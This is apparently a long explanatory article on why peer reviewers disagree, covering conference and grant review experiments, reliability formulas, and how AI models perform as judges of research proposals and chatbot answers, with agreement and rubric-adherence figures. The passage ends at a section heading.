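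A stricter conference would probably have been less consistent. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that a committee chose for a talk or a short "spotlight" presentation, one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common.

Authors had to reply to both sets of reviews, but for 50 papers they replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. This could have increased the disagreement between the committees in the 2021 results.

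According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), these are still the only two experiments that directly measure how often a new committee would change a conference's decision. Huang instead estimated the rate for ICLR from 134,912 public reviews, using a statistical model that separates differences between papers from differences between reviewers of the same paper. In simulations with this model, two committees judging the same paper disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers at the conferences from 2017 to 2025. Submissions grew about 24-fold in that time, but Huang found no robust trend in disagreement.

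The true rate may be somewhat higher. For committees of four, the method gave a disagreement rate of 21.9%, but the NeurIPS committees in 2021 disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors had not withdrawn. Huang points out that ICLR's public scores are from after the reviewers' discussion. If reviewers move towards each other's scores, the model counts their agreement as a property of the paper.

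### Mock panels for grant applications

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers showed no agreement about the quality of the applications, in either their ratings or their written critiques. They also showed no agreement on what rating a given number of strengths and weaknesses should lead to. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers, who was surprised that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but not with each other.

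Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported agreement in four mock panels using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterwards, but −0.05 between panels. Scores converged most in the panels that talked most about how to use the scale, though four panels are too few to show that this talk caused the convergence. Similarly, at NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews to 0.586 at the end.

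Reviewers may still be able to tell good applications from bad ones even when a study finds no agreement between them. The title of Hamilton's article suggests that the mock panels had the harder task of separating good applications from great ones. Researchers often measure reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works. If the works are all about equally good, reliability will be low even when reviewers give almost the same scores.

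Reviewers' scores can be close together and still have low reliability. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found an example in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. At one of them, the Foundation Dam, scores were on average only 0.54 points from the mean for the application, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was the smallest distance at any of the four funders, yet Dam's reviewers also had the lowest reliability because its applications received such similar scores. The choice of measure may also explain why Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), who also used the distance from the mean in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among reviewers of European Union fellowships and training grants.

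*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) gave a more precise estimate for NIH applications, using a larger experiment. In it, 412 scientists scored 48 proposals on NIH's five criteria and overall, with about 26 reviewers per proposal. The average of three overall scores had a reliability of only 0.2. Reliability was also low on the separate criteria, and was highest for the investigator criterion, at about 0.3 for three reviewers, perhaps because reviewers can count an applicant's grants and publications. All 48 proposals eventually won funding, half of them after revision, so this experiment too covered a limited range of quality. It also had no panel discussion.

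### Three sources of disagreement

Two reviewers of the same work may reach different verdicts because they give it different criterion scores, because they combine the scores differently, or because something outside the form influences them. Kitch and Shah write a verdict as *y* = *f*(*x*) + *w*, where *x* is the set of criterion scores, *f* the mapping and *w* everything else. If each reviewer has a separate mapping, the difference between the verdicts of reviewers 1 and 2 is

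*y*₁ − *y*₂ = [*f*₁(*x*₁) − *f*₁(*x*₂)] + [*f*₁(*x*₂) − *f*₂(*x*₂)] + [*w*₁ − *w*₂].

- *f*₁(*x*₁) − *f*₁(*x*₂) is the effect of different criterion scores, with reviewer 1's mapping applied to both sets.
- *f*₁(*x*₂) − *f*₂(*x*₂) is the effect of different mappings, both applied to reviewer 2's scores.
- *w*₁ − *w*₂ is the effect of anything else, such as mood or a merit that none of the criteria covers.

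Suppose two reviewers judge the same proposal on scales from 1 to 10. Reviewer 1 gives it 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, averages them to get 6, and adds a point because a colleague praised the project. Reviewer 2 gives it 4 for soundness and 6 for novelty and takes the lower score. Their verdicts are 7 and 4, a gap of three points. If both had only averaged their scores, the verdicts would have been 6 and 5, so one point of the gap comes from the criterion scores. Another comes from their different rules for combining scores, since reviewer 2 took the lower score of 4 instead of the average of 5. The third comes from the colleague's praise.

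This split depends on which reviewer's mapping is used to compare the two sets of criterion scores. Under reviewer 2's mapping, both sets give a 4, so the difference in mappings would account for the whole two-point gap. Averaging the two calculations assigns half a point to the criterion scores and one and a half to the mappings.

None of the experiments measures all three parts. The NeurIPS experiments measure total disagreement, and the 2021 data can't be divided into the three parts because the review form had an overall rating but no criterion scores. Forscher and colleagues had many people score the same proposals on each criterion, which is the best way to measure differences in criterion scores. Those scores were so unreliable that a shared mapping from scores to verdicts would probably have left much of the disagreement in place.

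Pier and colleagues came closest to observing reviewers turn criterion scores into verdicts differently, but they compared ratings with the number of strengths and weaknesses in the critiques. One serious weakness can matter more than five small ones, so two reviewers who list the same number may hold different opinions of the work. The study's result also seems to conflict with NIH records, in which a single weighted sum of the criterion scores accounts for about four fifths of the variation in preliminary verdicts. Both findings could be right if reviewers differ mainly earlier, when they decide what criterion score a weakness deserves.

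A review can differ from the community mapping because the reviewer turns criterion scores into a verdict differently, or because of outside influences. Kitch and Shah's estimate that a common mapping would change nearly 16% of ICLR decisions also includes both effects. To separate them, researchers would need many reviews from each person, since a reviewer's habit of weighing criteria should recur across reviews, unlike a passing mood.

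Hesselberg and colleagues had many reviews from some people, and they found that general strictness explains very little of the disagreement between reviewers. Adjusting every reviewer's scores to remove it would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. But this doesn't show that reviewers turn criterion scores into verdicts in the same way. A reviewer who gives novelty unusual weight will be harsher than colleagues on some applications and kinder on others, so their average score may look normal.

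### How many reviewers are enough?

Funders and conferences can make verdicts more reliable by averaging more of them. Suppose that differences between the works account for a share *r* of the variance in single scores, and that the rest varies independently from one reviewer to the next. Averaging over *n* reviewers leaves the differences between works unchanged and divides the remaining variance by *n*. The reliability of the average is then

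*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula.

If *r* is 0.3, for example, 3 of every 10 units of variance come from differences between the works and 7 from everything else. Averaging three reviewers' scores cuts the 7 to 2.33, which raises reliability to 3 / (3 + 2.33), or about 0.56. Averaging ten cuts the 7 to 0.7 and raises reliability to about 0.81, while nine reviewers would fall just short of 0.8.

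A reliability of 0.3 for a single reviewer is realistic for a large conference. In the 2014 experiment, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. If each committee had three reviewers per paper, the formula implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29. The reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 at the Norwegian funders, and the result from Forscher and colleagues implies only about 0.08.

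| Number of reviewers | Reliability if one reviewer's is 0.30 | Reliability if one reviewer's is 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Cortes and Lawrence estimated a higher *r* for single reviewers. They fitted a model that divides each score into a part common to all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once leniency is removed, about half of the variation comes from the paper and half from opinion, so *r* is about 0.5. Cortes and Lawrence considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But that correlation is between averages, and if *r* were 0.5, averages of three reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.75. As in Huang's model, some of the agreement attributed to the paper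 may have come from discussion within a committee, so personal opinion may account for more than half of the variation.

Having many reviewers judge each piece of work takes a lot of labour. Ten reviews for each of the 19,494 ICLR submissions that Kitch and Shah analysed would add up to about 195,000 reviews, while the conference collected about 76,000. The Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, but they used 3 to 5 on average.

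More careful reviewing and better forms might also help, but probably only a little. In the Norwegian data, scores from reviewers with more responsibility for an application were about 6% closer together. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to bring small gains. Shah and colleagues found that NIPS reviewers disagreed less in 2016, when four separate scores replaced the overall score, than in 2015. But the conference also began recruiting volunteer reviewers from among its authors in 2016, so the new form may not have been the cause.

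### Biases that averaging leaves in place

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent and tend to cancel out. If every reviewer overrates a certain kind of work by half a point, their average for that work will also be half a point too high, however many reviewers there are. The shared error can increase measured reliability, because it looks like a real difference between the works.

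Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, found a bias of this kind when they asked people to judge reviews instead of papers. They padded copies of ten NeurIPS 2022 reviews by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and adding other filler, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding new content. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers and area chairs, none of whom had seen the original reviews, to rate either a short version or a long one.

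The long versions averaged 4.29 on a 7-point scale and the short ones 3.73. Each average comes from about 230 people, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, and more evaluators would only have measured it more precisely. Area chairs also preferred the longer versions, but by a smaller margin than ordinary reviewers did.

Scoring the reviews on separate criteria did not prevent the bias. The evaluators also rated each review from −2 to 2 on whether it showed an understanding of the paper, covered everything required, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback. The padded versions scored higher on all four, with the largest difference (0.83 points) on coverage, although the padding covered nothing new.

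In the main part of the study, 7,740 people used the same form to give 24,638 evaluations of real reviews. Goldberg and colleagues learned the monotone mapping from criterion scores to overall scores that best fitted these evaluations. People's overall scores differed from this mapping by about 0.45 points on average, compared with 0.40 for reviews of papers at the same conference, after conversion to the same 7-point scale. People therefore differed about as much in how they combined criteria when judging reviews as when judging papers. When two people had rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, ignoring ties. The rate for papers at NIPS in 2016 was 25% to 30%.

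Authors rated reviews that favoured accepting their paper 1.4 points higher overall than reviews that favoured rejecting it, even when the reviews were of similar length and other people had rated them about equally. They also scored the favourable reviews about a point higher on the individual criteria. Yet Goldberg and colleagues found no benefit from fitting separate mappings for authors, reviewers and area chairs. As with the racial gap at NIH, the bias was already in the criterion scores, so an organiser who looked only for unusual mappings would probably miss it.

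The evaluators were volunteers, and their ratings had no consequences for anyone. If prizes for good reviewing depended on these ratings, evaluators might read more carefully, but they might also have more reason to be dishonest.

### When reviewers have good reason to disagree

The area chairs' comments on the 2021 experiment show that disagreement isn't always a mistake. Sometimes one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. In other cases, both knew about a paper's limitations but disagreed about how serious they were. Reviewers can check whether a proof is correct, but there may be no single right answer to how much a limitation should count. The researchers who judged safety proposals for *TASTE* also disagreed for a mixture of reasons, including misreadings.

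Hesselberg and colleagues found that scores from specialists chosen for their knowledge of a topic were about 15% further apart than scores from general panel members, though they had expected the specialists to agree more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* also reports slightly larger scoring differences between more expert reviewers. Experts may disagree more because their knowledge helps them recognise difficulties over which informed people reasonably differ. However, the Norwegian funders in the Hesselberg study did not assign reviewers at random, and they may have sent the hardest applications to specialists.

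A panel may choose reviewers because they will notice different things. For a proposal to test a new medical device, a statistician might see that the trial is too small, while a doctor sees that patients badly need the device. Their scores should differ at first. If the panel averaged them immediately, the statistician's warning would get only partial weight, even if the trial is too small to answer its question. The panel would do better to let the reviewers exchange reasons before giving a verdict. NeurIPS did something similar in 2021 when two committees disagreed about a paper. It accepted the paper unless the committee that opposed it had found a fatal flaw, and it rejected four papers for that reason.

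Making reviewers agree can also make their decisions worse. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting their references. The committees would agree perfectly but often be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if reviewers will make errors anyway, it may be better for the errors to vary. An unusual paper that one committee unfairly rejects then has a chance with another, which it wouldn't have if every committee shared the same bias.

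Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between the average review scores of 414 papers accepted in 2014 and their citations seven years later. But among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are more alike. Still, if reviewers can't predict which good papers will matter most, there is less reason to insist that they agree on how to rank those papers.

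Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful but argue that it needs a limit. If different reviewers would probably have reversed a funding decision, the outcome depended too much on who read the application, even if each reviewer had good reasons. A funder can reduce this problem without asking reviewers to think alike by assigning the same mix of expertise to every application. If both a statistician and a doctor review each medical proposal, their different views will affect every decision, and applicants' results won't depend on which of the two they get.

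## How criteria relate to verdicts when AI outputs are judged and when AI is the judge

In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had researchers and AI models judge the same AI-written proposals for AI safety research. The researchers disagreed with one another for many of the same reasons peer reviewers do, and most of the models agreed with the researchers about as often as a coin toss would.

### Ten researchers and 135 AI-written proposals

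Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals of about 280 words each, three for each of 45 questions. One question was what research would help a team whose defences do well in tests but fail against new attacks in real use.

The researchers gave each proposal three scores from 1 to 5. The high-level score covered the problem, the research question and the planned result, and the approach score covered the methods. The overall score ranged from 1, for a proposal comparable to the output of a typical language model, to 5, for one comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher. It was not a combination of the other two scores, so the researchers had to decide for themselves how to get from the narrower scores to a verdict, as ICLR reviewers do. They also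 rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

Four researchers scored each proposal alone, each taking about six minutes. They then split into two pairs, discussed disagreements for about four minutes per proposal, and revised their scores. The two pairs did not talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher in the other pair (guessing would give 50%).

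| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but the rise appears only among judgements that a researcher still felt strongly about after talking to a colleague. Across all levels of confidence, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before, so discussion alone did not produce the rise. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons.

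For those confident judgements, discussion does seem to have raised agreement between pairs more than averaging did. When Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's first scores with their partner's, agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than before. After discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* moved closer to people they had not spoken to, which suggests that some of them had corrected mistakes and not just given way to a partner. In the mock NIH panels, by contrast, discussion brought members of a panel closer together but did not bring panels closer to each other.

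Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models using only pairs of proposals with a clear winner. For each pair, one researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and score them at least two points apart overall. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

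The other researchers agreed with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, nobody in the other discussion group had read both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. This probably understates agreement, since people use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Neither figure applies to proposals in general, because the selection removed most of the hard choices.

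If researchers agree on only 77% of a test's answers, even a judge that was always right would also score below 100%. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and the researcher who set the test's answer and the one who checked it make mistakes independently and equally often. They would agree 77% of the time if each was right about 87% of the time, so a judge that was always right would score only about 87%.

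### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Fable 5, summarise the 129 disagreements, sort them into types and assign each a main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different views of importance, tractability or novelty, or of how to combine them | 21% |
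| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| The text confused both researchers | 6% |
| Doubt about how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which more time or better writing could reduce. Experiments could settle many of the disputes about expectations, though usually only after somebody had funded the research.

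The 21% is the closest figure here to the share of disagreements caused by different mappings, but it also includes disagreements about criterion scores, such as how novel a proposal is. Different mappings were therefore probably the main cause of less than a fifth of the disagreements, unless many were classified as "other". These figures are also rough, because an AI model did the sorting and each disagreement was given a single main cause even when people raised several.

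One of the recorded disagreements does look like a difference in mappings. A researcher ranked a proposal first because it was the simplest and most basic step, directly checking whether attempts to get round a model's safety training leave traces. Another disliked it for lacking novelty and preferred a different proposal. After they explained their reasons, the first researcher gave the two proposals equal scores, but both kept their original favourite. More discussion would hardly have helped, because neither had misunderstood anything.

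Low agreement also limits what raters can show about the quality of AI work. In a separate comparison, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to choose between AI-written proposals and reworded human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so a real difference in quality might not have shown up. The team also submitted two AI-written proposals to a real selection meeting without revealing who had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them.

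### How AI models did on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues showed each pair of proposals to 19 AI models and asked which one experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' answer 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and guessing could have produced any of their scores. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so even Fable 5 was only just above the range that guessing could produce.

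Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at other kinds of work. Fable 5 improved when it had more time to reason, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

The comparison with people is not quite even, because the researchers had talked to a partner before giving their final scores, while the models worked alone. Before discussion, the researchers' agreement with each other was also close to chance. It is fairer to say that the models did worse than confident researchers who had discussed the proposals, on pairs chosen because one such researcher saw a clear difference.

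The models had difficulty partly because they relied on a criterion that the rubric had told them to set aside. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When two proposals answered the same question, the models still based their explanations mainly on this criterion 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 affected pairs.

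Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same conditions, the model was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. An unsure judge would be right on about half, so a score this low, even on so few pairs, suggests that the model was applying the wrong standard fairly consistently.

Several models also gave different judgments when the order of the proposals changed. The probability Qwen3.7-Max gave to a proposal moved by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with only 4 for Fable 5. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and hurt others. Judging by their explanations, models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

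### Models recognise novelty but give it little weight

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable (more likely to be finished by two people in four months) and more novel. They correlated these criterion scores with each model's own overall preferences and with the researchers' answers. A positive correlation means the proposal with the higher score tended to win.

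| Model | Importance and model's own preference | Importance and researchers' answer | Novelty and model's own preference | Novelty and researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Opus 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.74 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The models favoured whichever proposal they rated as more important, but their importance ratings were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. The researchers tended to favour the proposals that the models rated as more novel, yet the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own preferences.

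For novelty, much of the gap seems to come from how the models turn criterion scores into verdicts. The models can produce novelty scores that carry useful information about the researchers' verdicts, but they fail to use that information in their own verdicts. An overseer who saw only the verdicts might conclude that the models couldn't tell a new idea from an old one. Asking for separate criterion scores lets overseers find this kind of error and perhaps correct it by changing the weights, although they would need to test any weights chosen from these 92 pairs on other pairs.

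Importance is harder to interpret. The researchers may have cared less about importance than the models did, or cared just as much but judged it differently. They did not score importance, tractability and novelty separately, so we don't know how they turned these criteria into verdicts. An AI model had also filtered the proposals several times before the researchers saw them. If that filter removed the proposals with unimportant aims, importance could do little to separate the rest, for the same reason that the environment score hardly mattered at NIH.

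Tractability correlated negatively with both the models' preferences and the researchers' answers, between −0.28 and −0.44. Ambitious proposals are harder to finish, so both groups may have been rewarding ambition and probably weren't penalizing feasibility itself.

It is also uncertain whether the researchers were right to favor novelty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which language technology researchers reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI's ideas could be novel but weaker on feasibility. A follow-up found that the gap between an idea's promise on paper and its results could grow once someone carried it out. If AI-written proposals tend to be stronger on novelty than on feasibility, a judge who weights novelty heavily will overrate them.

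A score on *TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, which may differ from good judgement about research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead of using human verdicts. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model chose experiments and interpreted the findings while a separate program did the coding. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The *TASTE* and *TasteVal* results are compatible because the models in *TasteVal* could correct themselves after each experiment, while a judge of proposals gets no such feedback. A model may be good at finding what works and still be poor at predicting which untested plan experienced people would choose.

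### How far an AI judge's criterion scores explain its verdicts

Many developers now use AI judges to rank other models. They typically give the judge a rubric and assume its verdicts follow from that rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called schematic adherence for testing this assumption.

They used Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. For each question, an AI judge compared one model's answer with a standard answer from another model. It rated the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered which criteria mattered most for that kind of question, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues converted all six judgements to a scale from 1 to 5 and fitted a weighted sum:

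*o*ᵢ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*f*ᵢ₁ + … + *β*₅*f*ᵢ₅ + *ε*ᵢ.

Here *o*ᵢ is the overall verdict in comparison *i*, *f*ᵢ₁ to *f*ᵢ₅ are the judge's five criterion scores, the *β*s are the weights that fit best, and *ε*ᵢ is whatever remains. A second version adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, so that a criterion can matter more at some levels or in combination with another. The fit of each version is

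*R*² = 1 − Σᵢ(*o*ᵢ − *ô*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ(*o*ᵢ − *ō*)²,

where *ô*ᵢ is the predicted verdict and *ō* the average verdict. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two *R*² values. Suppose a judge gives verdicts of 1, 3 and 5 and the formula predicts 2, 3 and 4. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so adherence is 1 − 2/8, or 75%.

A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), took the square root of the unexplained share to get an error size. This is the typical distance between actual and predicted verdicts, as a fraction of the verdicts' standard deviation. The table shows this error size for the 2025 results. "Reasoning" means the judge wrote out its thinking before it answered.

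| AI judge | Verdict variance not explained | Typical error relative to the spread of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 0.67 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 51.9% | 0.72 |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.77–0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 70.8% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 0.93–0.95 |

GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores explained roughly three quarters of the variation in its verdicts, about the same share as NIH criterion scores explained in panels' impact scores. At NIH, however, different groups of people gave the criterion scores and the final scores, so one would expect more consistency from a single judge that gives all five criterion scores and the verdict in one answer. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, predicting the verdict from all five criterion scores was hardly more accurate than always guessing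 the average verdict.

Low adherence has some innocent explanations. The judge was instructed to reconsider the weights for each kind of question, much as NIH instructed its reviewers to do for each application. A judge might reasonably stress correctness for an arithmetic problem and style for a poem, and no single set of weights could then fit its verdicts. Some of the unexplained variance also comes from the software, which recorded a tie when it could not find a verdict in a judge's output. Curved relationships and interactions between criteria can't be the main reason, because the more flexible version of the formula explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variance than the weighted sum.

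High adherence doesn't prove good judgement either, because a judge that chose its verdict first and then copied it into all five criterion scores would have perfect adherence. Low adherence is more informative because it shows that the criterion scores explain the verdict poorly, whichever came first.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar treat the part of a judge's verdict that the criterion scores don't explain as a bias to be controlled. They shrink the judge's scores towards the middle and add random noise so that small differences no longer look meaningful. This is a cautious way to report a ranking, but a verdict that departs from the criterion scores may reflect a real quality that the rubric leaves out, as may a reviewer's distance from the community mapping.

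### Five criteria that act like one

Feuer and colleagues found that, across the four judges, the average rank correlation between scores on most pairs of criteria was above 0.93. Conciseness scores were less correlated with the others, but they had little effect on the judges' verdicts. Correlations between NIH criteria, calculated differently, ranged from 0.55 to 0.75.

Such correlations could come from a halo effect or from the answers themselves. The answers came from AI systems of very different ability, and a weak system tends to produce answers that are wrong, incomplete and badly written. But correlations above 0.93 between every pair of criteria are hard to explain this way, since an answer can easily be correct but dull, or well written but false.

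Similar criterion scores also make it harder to attribute the unexplained variance to judges sensibly changing the weights. If a judge gives an answer nearly the same score on every criterion, any set of weights produces nearly the same verdict. If the scores for individual answers were as similar as the correlations suggest, changing weights could explain only a little of the variance. Most of it would have to come from chance or from considerations the judge did not record.

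A developer who looks only at the final ranking would see none of this. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into chess-style ratings, and the criteria explained about 99.8% of the differences in those overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the separate judgements. But part of the improvement is legitimate, because averaging over hundreds of questions removes independent errors, just as averaging over many reviewers does. A judge can therefore rank AI systems fairly well even if its verdict on any one answer is nearly worthless. This matters if the verdicts also serve as rewards in training, because the system then learns from answers one at a time.

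### Two AI reviewers and the human mapping

Conference reviews let us directly compare how people and AI models map criterion scores to overall ratings. Kitch and Shah used about 27,900 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, and about as many reviews of the same papers by each of two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70b. The review form had the same three criteria as in 2026, but the overall rating ran from 1 to 10. They fitted a separate monotone mapping to each group of reviews, using the method they later applied to ICLR 2026.

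| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70b | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared error that any monotone mapping could achieve | 0.321 | 1.139 | 1.251 |
| Squared distance from the human mapping | 0.971 | 5.157 | – |

The first row measures inconsistency. The square roots of its values show that GPT-4o's ratings were typically 0.6 points from its own best mapping, compared with about 1.1 points for both Llama and the human reviewers. The human figure includes differences between thousands of people, while each AI figure describes a single model, so Llama alone was about as inconsistent as the whole group of human reviewers.

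The second row compares the overall ratings that the mappings produce from the criterion scores people typically gave. GPT-4o's rating was about 1 point away from the human one, and Llama's was about 2.3 points away. GPT-4o's gap was larger than the amount by which its overall ratings typically departed from its own mapping. It applied a fairly stable rule that differed from the reviewers', so averaging repeated reviews of each paper would not have brought its ratings closer to theirs.

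The distance includes general leniency as well as differences in how reviewers weight the criteria. If a model combined the criteria exactly as people do but rated every paper two points higher, its squared distance would be 4, yet it would rank the papers in the same order. Some of Llama's 5.157 could come from a shift like this, which a conference could correct by subtracting a constant. Different weights would be a more serious problem, because they change which papers rank highest.

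GPT-4o may also have been less consistent than it appeared. It used a narrower range of criterion scores than the human reviewers did, and a reviewer who gives nearly every paper similar scores and ratings has little room to be inconsistent. Part of the comparison also rests on estimates, because some combinations of scores were given only by the human reviewers, and the method had to infer GPT-4o's ratings for these from neighbouring combinations.

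The GPT-4o and human mappings also seemed to differ in shape. Each extra point for presentation raised GPT-4o's overall rating by less than the previous point when soundness and contribution were both 2, but by more when both were 3. The human mapping was close to a straight line in both cases.

Kitch and Shah say that their analysis is too limited to support general conclusions about AI reviewers. Both models date from 2024 and, like the judges that Feuer and colleagues tested, are far behind current ones, so the exact figures probably no longer apply. The comparison does show that consistency and closeness to human judgement are separate properties, and an overseer has to measure each of them for every new judge.

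### Judging soundness alone

When a verdict rests on a single criterion, there are no scores to combine, so any errors must come from judging that criterion. Ho and colleagues tested 12 AI models on one criterion, soundness. From 35,209 ICLR submissions, they selected 1,099 papers whose reviewers had largely agreed about soundness. They labelled 641 as sound (an average soundness score of at least 3 out of 4) and 458 as unsound (an average of 2 or less). An AI model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. The 12 models had to decide whether the plan could properly test the hypothesis.

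With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. Ho and colleagues then used a stricter prompt that told the models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. This cut wrongful approvals to 19.9%, but it also cut the share of sound proposals the models recognised from 91.8% to 36.2%. The last column of the table averages the share of sound proposals recognised and the share of unsound proposals rejected. A judge that guessed, or gave every proposal the same answer, would get 50%.

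| Judge and prompt | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models, ordinary | 26.0% | 91.8% | 59% |
| All 12 models, strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 64.6% | 74.6% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 28.2% | 97.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 66.4% | 69% |

On average, the strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 went from being one of the best judges to rejecting everything. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, so an overseer can't assume that a prompt that works for one judge will work for another.

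One objection to the labels is that ICLR's reviewers had read whole papers and may have marked some down for results that the models never saw. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same limited text, with one researcher per proposal. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. This answers much of the objection, although a single expert's opinion is also an uncertain standard, as the low agreement in *TASTE* shows.

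When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model could recognise an experiment that plainly did not test the claim, but it missed many of the less obvious flaws that reviewers had noticed. Even an AI system that consulted related research approved about two thirds of the unsound proposals at its strictest threshold.

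If a judge calls nearly every proposal sound, soundness will hardly affect the ranking, however much weight the rubric gives it. Requiring a minimum soundness score won't help either, because most unsound proposals will meet it. Under the strict prompt, the same rule would reject most of the good proposals. The designer of a rubric therefore has to check how well the judge scores each criterion before deciding how to combine the scores.

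### A consistent judge can still be wrong

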